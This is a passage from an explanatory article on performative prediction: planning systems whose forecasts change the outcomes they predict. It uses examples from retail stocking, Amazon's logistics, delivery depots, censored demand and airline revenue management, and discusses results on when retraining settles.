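# Planning systems that act on forecasts they influence: how they fail and how to test them

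## What it means to act on a forecast that the action will change

Companies, hospitals, police forces and map services use planners, which are fully or partly automatic systems that turn forecasts into actions such as orders, treatments, patrols or routes. A retailer's software predicts how many heaters a town will buy and sends that many to the nearest warehouse. A map service predicts which road will be quick and sends drivers down it. The action often changes the outcome that the planner forecast. Heaters stored nearby arrive sooner, so more people buy them, and the quick road slows down as it fills with cars.

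In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call a prediction's causal influence on its own target performativity. A forecast that has this influence is a performative forecast. Because most planners learn from records of past outcomes, the influence also extends to later forecasts. This creates a feedback loop in which the forecast shapes the action, the action shapes the data, and the data shape the next forecast.

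### Once round the loop

In a hypothetical example, a warehouse stocks one model of electric heater for one town, and a planner restocks it every week.

1. **Records.** The planner starts from past sales of about 100 heaters a week. Those sales already depended on how much stock earlier orders had put on the shelf, so the planner's actions are in the data before the first forecast.
2. **Forecast.** The model predicts sales of 120 for the coming week. Nothing outside the computer has changed yet.
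3. **Order.** The planner brings the stock up to 120, where a forecast of 100 would have led it to hold 100. This is the action.
4. **Outcome.** In an ordinary week 100 people would buy a heater. A cold snap brings 9 more. The fuller shelf lets the shop promise next-day delivery to more addresses, and that brings another 6, who would otherwise have bought elsewhere. Sales come to 115, and the last 6 are the planner's doing.
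5. **New records.** The database gains one row, with 115 sales in it. Nothing in the row separates the 100 from the 9 and the 6.
6. **Retraining.** The retailer fits the model again with the new row included. The effect of the order is now part of the model, and the next order follows from it.

With a forecast of 100 for the same week, the cold snap still brings 9 extra buyers but the other 6 never appear, so 109 people want a heater. The shop has only 100 to sell, so it records 100 sales. The model then retrains on 100 instead of 115, although the town and the weather are the same. Of that difference of 15, 6 comes from lower demand and 9 from sales the shop lost because it ran out of heaters.

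A counterfactual is what would have happened under a different action. If the warehouse that held 120 heaters had held 100 instead, it would have sold 100 that week. Its records cover only the week that actually happened, so they seldom show how much its orders affected sales.

The loop is easy to confuse with two other things in the example, ordinary forecast error and change that the planner did not cause. Ordinary forecast error is a miss on a target that the forecast does not affect, as when a forecaster predicts 10 millimetres of rain and 14 fall. The cold snap is a change that the planner did not cause. It brings in 9 extra buyers, more than the 6 brought in by the fuller shelf, but it is exogenous, meaning that the planner's actions have no influence on it. Machine-learning practitioners use the term distribution shift for any case in which new data stop resembling old data. Hardt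 and Mendler-Dünner's framework isolates the shift caused by using the model itself.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better model or more data will reduce ordinary error, and retraining will usually correct for a colder climate. But when the planner's own orders affect the data, retraining changes the orders, which changes the data again. This problem is hard to detect from the size of the error. The heater forecast missed by only 5, but it would have missed by 11 without the 6 sales that the extra stock brought in.

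The heater forecast was self-fulfilling because it made the predicted outcome, high sales, more likely. A forecast can be self-fulfilling without coming exactly true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video service that predicts a visitor will like a clip, displays it prominently because of that prediction, and gets the click as a result. A self-defeating forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely, as when a service reports light traffic on a route and drivers switch to it. In the warehouse, a forecast that heaters will run out on Thursday might prompt a delivery on Wednesday that prevents the shortage. The forecast would then be wrong, but it would have led to the result the retailer wanted, so a self-defeating forecast is not necessarily a fault in the planner.

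Probability forecasts are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, of all the weeks to which the planner gave a 30% chance of selling out, about 30% do sell out. Because this check uses outcomes that came after the orders, a planner can pass it even when its orders are a large part of the reason its forecasts came true. The retailer also can't learn from the check what would have happened with other orders.

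### Morgenstern and Merton

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote a thesis disputing many colleagues' hope that new statistical methods would let them predict the course of the economy. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount his argument, any forecast published with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. Morgenstern held that forecasts of social events generally have this problem, unlike forecasts of natural events. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that his conclusion was too strong by proving that a public forecast can still come true under fairly mild conditions.

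The sociologist Robert K. Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) made the other half of the subject famous. In its best-known example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors hurry to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. For Merton, the prophecy starts as a false belief and becomes true through the behaviour it causes. The term is broader in planning, since the heater forecast need not have been false to begin with. Merton also remarked that the prophet will cite events as proof of having been right from the start. A retailer can make the same mistake if it scores its planner on sales the planner helped to create.

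Morgenstern and Merton were thinking of statements that people hear and believe. Grunberg and Modigliani accordingly separated public predictions, which can alter events, from private ones, which cannot. A warehouse forecast fits neither description well. No shopper sees it, but it alters events because the warehouse sends out lorries based on it. A modern planner also makes a separate forecast for each product, place or person, rather than a single pronouncement about the national economy, and the effects add up.

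### Moving stock before anyone orders

Predictive logistics means forecasting demand by product and place and moving goods in advance. Every shop that stocks its shelves before opening does this on a small scale. The most ambitious published scheme is Amazon's patent *Method and system for anticipatory package shipping* (Spiegel, McKenna and colleagues, 2011), which describes shipping a parcel before anyone has bought its contents. Amazon filed the application in December 2004, and the US patent office granted the patent on 27 December 2011.

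The central claim is narrower than popular accounts of it. It covers a company that packs an item, hands it to an outside carrier with a destination area but deliberately no complete delivery address, and supplies the address while the parcel is travelling. A further claim adds that the parcel leaves before a customer has placed an order. In the inventors' example, the company sends out a parcel marked only 981, the first three digits of Seattle postcodes. If a Seattle customer orders the item, the company's computer looks for the nearest suitable parcel and sends the address to the sorting hub, which prints a label. If the order comes from Austin, the hub redirects the parcel. If no order comes, the parcel can go to another area or back to the warehouse.

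The forecasts use a customer's purchases, wish lists and page views, and how long the cursor hovers over a link. For a new novel in a series, the model can use the previous book's demand pattern. Two other features feed the planner's actions back into its calculations.

The forecasting model takes the company's parcels in transit as an input. When many units of an item are already on the road, its forecasts make the planner less likely to send more, and when there are few, more likely. This is a sensible use of feedback because it accounts for what the planner has already sent.

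The other feature influences the customer. Suppose a parcel is nearing the end of its time in Seattle and returning it would cost, say, $8. Spiegel and colleagues propose finding a nearby customer who has shown interest and offering a discount of up to that amount "as an inducement to convert the potential interest into an order". A valued customer might receive the parcel as a gift. The planner forecast that somebody in Seattle would buy the item, and the discount can make that forecast come true. Unless the sales record includes the discount, the next forecast will treat the sale as ordinary demand.

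Amazon obtained a second patent under the same title. Its claims, reproduced in RPX's *Method and system for anticipatory package shipping*, cover how to handle parcels that are already in transit but that no one has ordered. Chain Store Age's *Amazon patents ‘anticipatory shipping’* dates the grant to December 2013 and notes that Amazon had not said publicly whether it had ever used the technique. The patent alone is poor evidence that Amazon uses it.

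The US network that Amazon actually runs, which Sinha, Agte and colleagues (2026) describe in *Regionalize and Scale*, looks more conventional. Warehouses hold unsold stock, and workers or machines pick, pack and label an item for shipping only after a customer orders it and software assigns the order to a warehouse. Amazon anticipates demand by choosing where to hold the stock. In early 2023 it divided the country into eight largely self-sufficient regions, and its analysis favoured holding fast-selling goods in each region and managing slow sellers nationally. The share of orders filled entirely within the customer's region rose from 62% to 76% in the first half of that year. Amazon was making other changes too, and Sinha and colleagues say that for some measures they could not tell exactly how much each change contributed.

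They also give a small model of a planner whose decisions invalidate its own estimates. Customers are spread evenly along a road of length 1 and together place one order per unit of time. Warehouses at 0 and 0.4 can each process half an order per unit of time, and parcels travel one road-length per unit of time. The software sends every order to whichever warehouse will deliver soonest. At first, the warehouse at 0.4 is faster for everyone beyond 0.2, so it receives 0.8 orders per unit of time and a queue builds up. The queue grows until it adds a wait of 0.4, and average delivery time settles at 0.5. Splitting the customers at the midpoint of the road in advance avoids the queue and reduces the average to 0.3. Each of the software's assignments was the best available given the queue at that moment, but together they caused the queue. By Sinha and colleagues' account, Amazon's national network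 had gradually reached a similar state.

### How much runs without approval in late 2026

Amazon automates much of its order assignment, buying and inventory placement. Its order-assignment software handles millions of orders a day and settles more than 90% of new ones in under a second, too fast for a person to approve each choice. Amazon Science's *re:MARS revisited* presents a 2022 talk on a "hands-off-the-wheel" system that decides what to buy, how much, and where to put it. More recently, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, said the company's forecasting models cover over 400 million items, with tens of millions of products distributed each week. A recruitment notice that appears to come from Amazon describes automated inventory decisions worth hundreds of millions of dollars a week.

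Amazon also describes a newer forecasting model that adds weather patterns and holiday schedules to the sales history that earlier systems relied on. The system's actions affect sales history but not the weather, so the addition helps with cold snaps but doesn't solve the heater problem. According to Mass Market Retailers' *Amazon unveils three AI innovations to boost package delivery*, the model was active in the United States, Canada, Mexico and Brazil.

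All of this evidence comes from Amazon, which has reasons to make it impressive. AWS sells the tools that it credits for the forecasts, and the recruitment notice is meant to attract applicants. The paper by Sinha and colleagues is by far the most informative of these sources, but they thank Amazon's legal, public relations and investor relations teams for help in preparing it. It seems safe to accept that the automation is large-scale, since so many separate accounts depend on it, but the claimed benefits call for more caution.

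For other companies the best recent evidence is a survey published in November 2026 by a logistics laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Mecalux, a supplier of warehouse equipment and software. Nearly 2,000 supply-chain and warehouse professionals in 21 countries answered it. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational* (2026) gives the main results, some of which concern present use and some expectations:

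| What respondents reported | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| **In use now** | | |
| Agentic AI at large scale or fully integrated | 56% | organisations |
| AI moves inventory without human approval | 51% | agentic AI applications |
| AI corrects data without human approval | 42% | agentic AI applications |
| AI makes commitments to customers without approval | 22% | agentic AI applications |
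| AI makes financial decisions without approval | 12% | agentic AI applications |
| **Expected by 2028** | | |
| AI makes or executes over a quarter of operational warehouse decisions autonomously | 57% | organisations |

Agentic AI here means software that plans and carries out steps towards a goal with little human intervention. The 51% is a share of such applications, not of stock or warehouses. The count may exclude older automatic reordering software. Most commonly, the AI works within set limits while employees watch and can step in. About three in four applications had been at their current stage for less than a year, and only 36% of the agentic ones had significant gains that were measured and documented.

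The two largest figures on unapproved decisions, those for moving inventory and correcting data, matter most for the feedback loop. Moving inventory is the order step in the heater example. Correcting data changes the records more directly, because the software edits the history on which a later forecast may be based.

The 57% for 2028 is what managers expect, and those who publish it gain if other managers come to expect the same. Mecalux's chief executive said that the research gives "our clients" a clear map of where the technology works. The MIT laboratory also has an interest. Its parent centre, MIT CTL (2026), announced in March that the laboratory and Mecalux had developed a tool that recommends stock levels across warehouses. The logistics company DHL has a similar interest in its own outlook. MHW Magazine's *Logistics enters new AI era as systems begin acting autonomously* reports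 DHL's view, from September 2026, that agentic AI "could" anticipate shortages, reroute shipments and adjust transport capacity in real time, but DHL gives no count of systems that already do this.

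## Whether forecasts and outcomes settle, cycle or run away

The heater shop sold 115 heaters when the forecast was 120, and 100 when the forecast was 100. A response function gives the outcome for every forecast the planner might make. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write it as y = R(ŷ), where ŷ ("y-hat") is the forecast and y is the outcome after the planner acts on that forecast. A forecast that comes exactly true is a fixed point of R, meaning that ŷ = R(ŷ). The forecast of 100 was a fixed point only because the shop ran out of heaters.

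### The fixed-point argument of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices, and Simon wrote about election forecasts, which can draw voters to the predicted winner or to the underdog. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the three writers' answer to Morgenstern requires only that R be continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Suppose a pollster forecasts that a candidate will win a share ŷ of the vote, and the candidate then wins R(ŷ). The gap between outcome and forecast, R(ŷ) − ŷ, is zero or above for a forecast of 0% and zero or below for a forecast of 100%, because no share lies outside that range. If the gap changes continuously with the forecast, it must be zero for at least one forecast between 0% and 100%, and that forecast comes true even though the voters have read it.

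This proves that such a forecast exists but doesn't give the pollster a way to find it. There may be several such forecasts. Merton's bank has two, since a forecast that nobody will withdraw and a forecast that everybody will can each come true. The argument fails if the response to the forecast jumps, as when a manager sends an extra delivery only if the forecast passes a cutoff.

### When each forecast copies the last outcome

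Most planners don't know R, so they look at what happened and adjust. Suppose a depot forecasts how many parcels will be late each day and calls in extra staff in proportion. Without extra staff, 60 parcels would be late. The extra staff prevent one late parcel for every two forecast, so a forecast of ŷ leads to y = 60 − 0.5ŷ late parcels. The depot uses each day's outcome as the next day's forecast. If the first forecast is 44, the next three are 38, 41 and 39.5, and the forecasts settle at 40, the only forecast that matches its outcome.

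At a busier depot, 100 parcels would be late without extra help. The managers overreact, calling in enough help to rescue three parcels for every two forecast to be late, so y = 100 − 1.5ŷ. The fixed point is still 40, but starting from 44, the forecasts run 34, 49, 26.5, 60.25, each further from 40 than the last.

The difference between the depots comes from the slope of the response. At the first depot, each error, measured from 40, is the previous one multiplied by −0.5, so the errors shrink from 4 to −2, 1 and −0.5. At the busier depot the multiplier is −1.5, and the errors grow from 4 to −6, 9 and −13.5. They can't keep growing, because the number of late parcels can't fall below zero. Within a few days the forecasts alternate between 0 and 100. When the forecast is 100, the depot brings in so many staff that nothing is late. The next day's forecast is therefore 0, and the depot keeps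 all those staff at home, so 100 parcels are late.

A simple remedy is partial updating, in which the planner moves its forecast only part of the way to the new outcome. The table compares setting the forecast equal to the last outcome with moving it halfway there.

| Response | Copying the last outcome | Moving halfway |
|---|---|---|
| y = 60 − 0.5ŷ | 44, 38, 41, 39.5: settles at 40 | 44, 41, 40.25, 40.06: settles at 40 |
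| y = 80 − ŷ | 44, 36, 44, 36: cycles | 44, 40, 40, 40: settles at 40 |
| y = 100 − 1.5ŷ | 44, 34, 49, 26.5: swings grow | 44, 39, 40.25, 39.94: settles at 40 |
| y = 1.5ŷ − 20 | 44, 46, 49, 53.5: runs away | 44, 45, 46.25, 47.81: runs away more slowly |

If the response has slope b and the planner moves the forecast a fraction λ of the way to the latest outcome, each round multiplies the error by 1 − λ(1 − b). At the busier depot b is −1.5, so any λ below 0.8 prevents runaway overcorrection and brings the forecasts back to 40. The last row of the table is a self-fulfilling response, in which every extra unit in the forecast adds 1.5 units to the outcome. The multiplier there exceeds 1 however small the steps are, so partial updating slows the runaway but doesn't stop it.

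A planner can sometimes work out the slope from its own history. The method in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) needs three consecutive forecasts. The busier depot's first three were 44, 34 and 49, so a change of −10 led to a change of +15, and the slope is 15 / −10 = −1.5. The depot can then solve for the stable forecast, 40, and use it next. This works only if the response is a straight line and conditions stay the same for all three rounds. If the weather changes in between, the ratio includes the weather's effect as well as the planner's.

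### From one forecast to a model

A retailer's planning system forecasts demand for thousands of products, so retraining it changes the rule that produces the forecasts, not just one number. In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt extended the fixed-point idea to such rules and founded the theory of performative prediction.

In this notation, θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D gives the data that results from using a model, so D(θ) is the population of records the retailer would see after using model θ. A loss function, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome, scores the model on each record. The basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it leaves out cold snaps and the lasting effects of earlier models.

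A model θ is stable if it has the lowest average loss on D(θ), the data that result from using it. To test for stability, the retailer keeps those data fixed and checks whether any other model would have fitted them better. If none would, retraining returns the same model. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest average loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own use would produce.

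The retailer can check stability with the records it already has, by retraining the model and seeing whether it changes. Optimality is much harder to check, because the retailer would have to compare its model with every other model, each on the data it would produce if deployed, and the retailer has never seen those data (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the retailer's data give it no reason to doubt the model.

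### The retraining theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, if εβ/γ < 1. The three symbols have these meanings:

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The distance between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift the records of one to turn it into the other.
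- β (beta) measures smoothness. It limits how quickly the slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, changes when a record changes.
- γ (gamma) measures strong convexity, the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A high γ means a steep-sided valley with a well-defined bottom.

If the loss for the depots is half the squared error, β and γ are both 1 and ε is the absolute value of the response's slope. The condition then requires a slope between −1 and 1, as in the table.

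The proof compares two models, θ and φ. Retraining on their data produces the models G(θ) and G(φ), respectively. The average loss on φ's data is lowest at G(φ), so its slope there is zero. Switching to θ's data moves the data by at most ε times the distance between θ and φ, which changes the slope at G(φ) by at most εβ times that distance. Because the loss curves upwards by at least γ, the new minimum, G(θ), must lie within εβ/γ times that distance of G(φ). When εβ/γ is below 1, every round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that they converge to one fixed point.

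The ratio also determines how quickly the model settles. At 0.5, ten rounds of retraining cut the distance to the stable model about a thousandfold, but at 0.95 the same reduction can take 135 rounds. A retailer that retrains weekly would need more than two and a half years, and the town and its shoppers would change in that time.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any of the assumptions is missing. In one counterexample, the parameter lies between −1 and 1 and the loss is a straight line, with no curvature, so the best model on any data is at one end of the range. An arbitrarily weak response can then make retraining jump between −1 and 1 forever. Even ordinary linear regression with squared error does not meet the curvature requirement on every record unless the modeller adds a penalty on large parameters.

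In another of their examples, the outcome changes abruptly when the forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose a shop will certainly run out of heaters unless a lorry makes an emergency delivery, and the planner sends the lorry whenever it puts the chance of running out at one half or more. It forecasts 1, the lorry comes, and the shop doesn't run out. The planner retrains on that outcome and forecasts 0, so no lorry comes and the shop runs out. The forecasts keep alternating between 1 and 0, and each is as wrong as possible. No stable model exists. The performative optimum is a forecast of one half, which is still wrong by one half every week.

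The theory also covers partial updating, in which the retailer doesn't refit the model completely but moves its parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on the newest data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this also converges if the response is weak enough. Smaller steps stabilised a strong response at the busier depot, but a general guarantee needs this condition because it must also cover self-fulfilling responses, which smaller steps cannot stabilise when they are strong.

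A retailer can release each small model update immediately, or it can collect more data under the current model and refine the next version offline before release. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that frequent release works well when the model has little influence on the data. When the influence is stronger, waiting converges faster, and it takes fewer releases but more data. Both schedules are guaranteed to converge when εβ/γ is below 1, so a retailer cannot rely on less frequent retraining to stabilize a loop in which the data respond too strongly to the model.

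### A stable model is not always the most accurate one

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to separate the stable model from the optimum. A feature x is either +1 or −1. It might mark products from two suppliers, with y = 1 if a product sells out. The chance of selling out is

P(y = 1 | x) = 1/2 + μx + εθx.

The term μx is a real difference between the suppliers, and εθx is the effect of the forecast. The model forecasts 1/2 + θx, so θ is how far its forecasts are from one half. Its loss is squared error.

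With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, retraining on data collected under a model with parameter θ gives a new value of μ + εθ. Starting from zero, θ goes to 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139, and settles at μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.143, where retraining no longer changes it. The model then forecasts a 64.3% chance of selling out for one supplier's products and 35.7% for the other's. It is perfectly calibrated, because products sell out at exactly those rates.

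To find the optimum, θ has to vary both in the forecasts and in the data they influence. The expected squared error of a model on its own data is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is smallest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. The forecasts are then 75% and 25%, but products sell out at rates of 67.5% and 32.5%, so the optimal model overstates the true departure from one half, which is 0.175. Its expected squared error is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.2250 against 0.2296.

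The less truthful forecast has the lower error because it makes the outcomes easier to predict. A coin that lands heads 67.5% of the time is easier to predict than one that lands heads 64.3% of the time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the change in error into learning, or fitting the data as they are, and steering, or moving the data to where the error is lower. If the retailer switches from the stable model to the optimum, the worse fit to the existing data raises the error by 0.0115, but the shift in outcomes lowers it by 0.0161.

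Training would not necessarily produce a predictor that achieves that gain, and ordinary retraining leads away from it. If a retailer started with θ at 0.25, the first retraining would give 0.175, the second 0.1525, and further retraining would bring θ back to 0.143.

The stable model and the optimum are close when the model has little influence on the data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, with a strongly convex loss, the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data, ε measures how strongly the model influences the data, and γ measures how strongly convex the loss is. For a retailer whose orders strongly affect its sales, this bound may be too large to show that the two are close.

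### What to do when the response is strong

The theorem left open whether the difficulty above εβ/γ = 1 comes from retraining or from the problem itself. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that it comes from the problem itself. Once the ratio is slightly above 1, finding even one approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Such problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general way to find one.

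The difficulty remains with squared error and a straight-line response, even when the ratio is only slightly above 1. For a tolerance of 0.001 in the measure of stability that Anagnostides and colleagues use, hard cases exist with a ratio below 1.07. The busier depot had a ratio of 1.5, but its managers had an easy remedy because they had only one number to set and could search between values that were too high and too low. The hard cases have many parameters that affect one another. They are also worst cases, so a particular planner with a ratio above 1 may still settle.

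A modeller can force the loop to settle by adding a penalty on large forecasts. Suppose a product would sell 20 units unaided, and the shop promotes it so heavily that each unit in the forecast adds 1.5 to sales. With no penalty, the forecasts grow without limit. In Hardt's formula, a penalty of strength δ divides each new forecast by 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the forecasts settle at 40 but sales settle at 80, so the shop keeps forecasting half of what it sells.

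Hardt accepts that the absolute numbers are off but argues that the ranking survives. If a click on a video is 90% due to its place on the page and 10% to its quality, repeated retraining should eventually order the videos by quality. This works when the platform's influence is equally strong for every item, but it can fail otherwise, as Hardt's own formula for unequal influence shows. For example, one product would sell 10 units unaided and gains 1.5 for each unit forecast, while another would sell 20 unaided and gains 0.5. Under the same penalty, their forecasts settle at 20 and about 13, so the product with lower unaided sales ranks first.

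*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the hardness result by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. The planner keeps every model it has used and picks one at random for each forecast. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

To build one, the retailer runs a no-regret algorithm, which updates the model each round so that, over enough rounds, its average loss is lower than, or arbitrarily close to, that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. This guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, so it also holds when shoppers react to the model. The rest of the proof shows that the records drawn in each round fairly represent the data the model would produce on average, because the retailer fixed the model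 before drawing them. The proof assumes nothing about how people respond, so their responses may jump.

Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex. In the emergency-delivery example, it gives forecasts of 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, which approach one half. Farina and Perdomo's bound implies that after 100 rounds, no fixed model could beat a random mixture of these forecasts by more than 0.056 in average squared error. The randomness is essential because if the planner always forecast one half instead, the lorry would come every week, the shop would never run out, and retraining would return 0.

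The same proof covers several planners that share a market. Earlier guarantees required the square root of the sum of the planners' squared ratios to be below 1. Four retailers with a ratio of 0.6 each would settle if each were alone, but their combined value is 1.2, so those guarantees do not cover them. If each retailer runs a no-regret algorithm, the mixture of their joint histories is stable no matter how many retailers there are.

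All this requires deploying many versions of a model, and deployment is often the expensive part. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) presents a procedure that needs fewer versions. It deploys a model, uses the resulting data to estimate which direction would lower the loss, rules out the part of the parameter space in the opposite direction, and repeats. Afterwards it computes how often to use each version. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the number of versions grows as d·log(1/a), where d is the number of parameters and a is the tolerance. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better when a is small. Five parameters and a tolerance of one in a thousand require on the order of 50 versions. A model with a million parameters would require millions, so the method suits small models.

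They also show that when the ratio is at most 1, the average of the models in such a mixture is itself a stable model, so randomness is unnecessary. Their guarantee requires a convex loss, one with no humps or separate valleys. They give a non-convex example in which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 1/4. The guarantee doesn't cover most large neural networks, because their losses are generally non-convex.

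### Weather, trends and fresh data

Real planners also face changes that they did not cause. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats a share α of each round's data as exogenous and lets the rest respond to the model. The condition for retraining becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ < 1. A planner with εβ/γ = 1.5 would therefore meet the condition if 40% of its data were beyond its influence, because 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9.

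The exogenous share steadies the loop, but it also makes the stable model move as conditions change. Each retraining moves the planner toward the previous round's stable model. If the stable model moves by one unit per round, then by Lee and Zrnic's argument the planner stays within about 2 units of it in the long run when the ratio, after the adjustment for α, is 0.5, and within about 10 units when the ratio is 0.9. Their bound on the total extra loss grows with the total distance the stable model travels. Retraining can follow a slow trend in heater sales, but it can't keep up if the stable model jumps around from week to week.

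Hardt applies similar arithmetic to language models, which learn to predict the next word and increasingly train on text that earlier models wrote. If a fixed fraction of each new training set is real text, the distance between the model's distribution and that of real text shrinks by the same factor every round. With 10% real text, 44 rounds reduce the distance to 1% of its starting value. The distance still shrinks to zero if the real fraction declines over time, as long as the fractions add up to infinity.

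Keeping all the old data makes the error shrink much more slowly. If each round adds one part real text and nine parts generated text to a growing pool, halving the error takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Hardt's calculation assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round. It therefore leaves out a large part of the worry about training on generated text, which is that a finite sample can miss rare words and phrases, and the next model then never learns them.

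### Stable forecasts and bad outcomes

A stable model can be the least accurate one available. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier proofs that this happens in the worst case. For example, suppose a product sells out with probability 0.1 + 0.8θ when the forecast probability is θ, because the shop promotes what it expects to sell. The ratio is 0.8, so retraining converges to a forecast of 0.5. The product then sells out half the time, and the expected squared error is 0.25. Every other forecast from 0 to 1 has a lower expected error, and forecasts of 0 and 1 have the lowest, 0.10.

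Those two forecasts are equally accurate, but the product sells out 10% of the time with one and 90% of the time with the other. Squared error gives the shop no basis for choosing between them. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) makes the general point that accurate forecasts and good outcomes are separate goals, and a loss that rewards only one does not measure the other.

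In the emergency delivery example, less accurate forecasts can lead to better outcomes. If the shop forecasts every week that it will run out of heaters, and sends the lorry every week, it never runs out and its forecasts are always wrong. The stable mixture has a quarter of the squared error, but with it the shop runs out about every other week. The retailer should therefore prefer the forecasts that are always wrong, unless the lorry costs more than the lost sales.

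Kim and Perdomo propose a model that estimates the probability of each outcome under each decision the planner could take, rather than making a single forecast. The planner then chooses the decision that best serves its owner's goal, and the owner can change that goal without training a new model. The method applies where decisions change what happens to a person or product but not which people or products the planner deals with. It also needs data from randomly assigned decisions, which a planner that has always followed its own forecasts does not have.

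## Records that show only what the planner allowed to happen

A forecast can match a planner's records exactly even though the records leave out much of what happened. A shop that sells out of heaters records only the number it sold, whether one more person wanted a heater or fifty more did. A police force learns of drug dealing mainly in the streets it patrols, and a hospital sees how patients fare without treatment only among those it chose not to treat. This is selective observation, in which the planner's actions determine which outcomes enter its data. It can make the planner's forecasts wrong even if those actions don't affect demand or crime.

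### A shop that stocks what it sold last time

Suppose a shop sells boxes of salad that spoil overnight. Each day 80, 100 or 120 customers want one, with equal chance. The shop's records follow a simple rule:

sales = min(demand, stock)

Censored demand is demand that goes unrecorded because the stock has run out. Suppose the shop keeps its stock at one level long enough to get a reliable average of recorded sales, then resets its stock to that average and repeats the process. With 100 boxes, it sells 80 on a third of days and 100 on the rest, an average of 93.3. With 93.3 boxes (allowing fractions), the average is 88.9. Each round reduces the gap between the stock level and 80 by a third.

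| Forecast and stock | Average recorded sales | Average miss of the forecast | Customers turned away per day, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 93.3 | 88.9 | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| 88.9 | 85.9 | 3.0 | 14.1 |
| 85.9 | 84.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 80, in the end | 80 | 0 | 20 |

At 80 the shop sells exactly what it forecast every day, and on two days in three it turns customers away. Forecast error shrinks as stock falls toward 80, so a manager who judges the planner by its error will see steady improvement. Starting with more stock only delays the fall, because a shop that begins with 120 boxes sells 100 on average and stocks 100 next. Between 80 and 120 the slope of the response is never more than 2/3, so the loop meets the condition of the retraining theorem and the forecasts reliably converge to 80, a bad level. Any level below 80 sustains itself, so if a mistaken forecast ever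 leads the shop to stock 70, it will sell 70 and stock 70 again.

Few retailers aim to stock only the average. The textbook rule for goods that spoil, from the "newsvendor problem", weighs the cost of having one unit too few, c_u, against the cost of having one too many, c_o. The best stock is the smallest amount that covers demand on a share q = c_u/(c_u + c_o) of days. If a missed sale costs $4 and an unsold box costs $1, q is 0.8 and the shop should stock 120. But a shop that has never stocked more than 100 has no day with sales above 100 in its records, so applying the rule to those records can't give a stock level above 100, though it can give a lower one after a run of slow days.

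Planners often add a safety margin to the forecast, which slows the fall but may not prevent it. Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, simulated a year of daily restocking in which each forecast set the next day's stock, and the stock capped the sales used in later forecasts. The planner aimed to have enough stock on 80% of days. With ordinary exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives recent ones more weight, it had enough on only 50.9%. *Tobit Exponential Smoothing* (2024) describes a related case study in which demand was fairly stable and the planner aimed for 70%. It traces a collapse to a poor forecast in the fifth week, which led to lost sales and then to a lower forecast. Ordinary smoothing never recovered.

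Pedregal and Trapero concede that such a collapse is unrealistic in a shop with a manager, who would notice the empty shelves and override the forecast. Their simulation is therefore a better guide to what happens when nobody reviews the orders.

### Airline seats and the spiral-down effect

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses a similar fall in airline revenue. An airline sells the same seats at a full fare and a cheap fare, and holds some back for full-fare customers. The number it holds back is called the protection level. Under Littlewood's rule, a standard method from 1972, the airline protects another seat as long as the full fare times the chance of selling that seat at full fare exceeds the cheap fare. If the full fare is f₁ and the cheap fare is f₂, the protection level is the number of seats that covers full-fare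 demand on a share 1 − f₂/f₁ of flights.

The rule assumes that full-fare demand is the same however many cheap seats are on offer. But many customers would pay the full fare if they had to and take a cheap seat if they can get one, so full-fare sales depend on the protection level. An airline that treats those sales as the full-fare demand will protect fewer seats, sell more cheap ones, record still fewer full-fare sales, and lower the protection level again.

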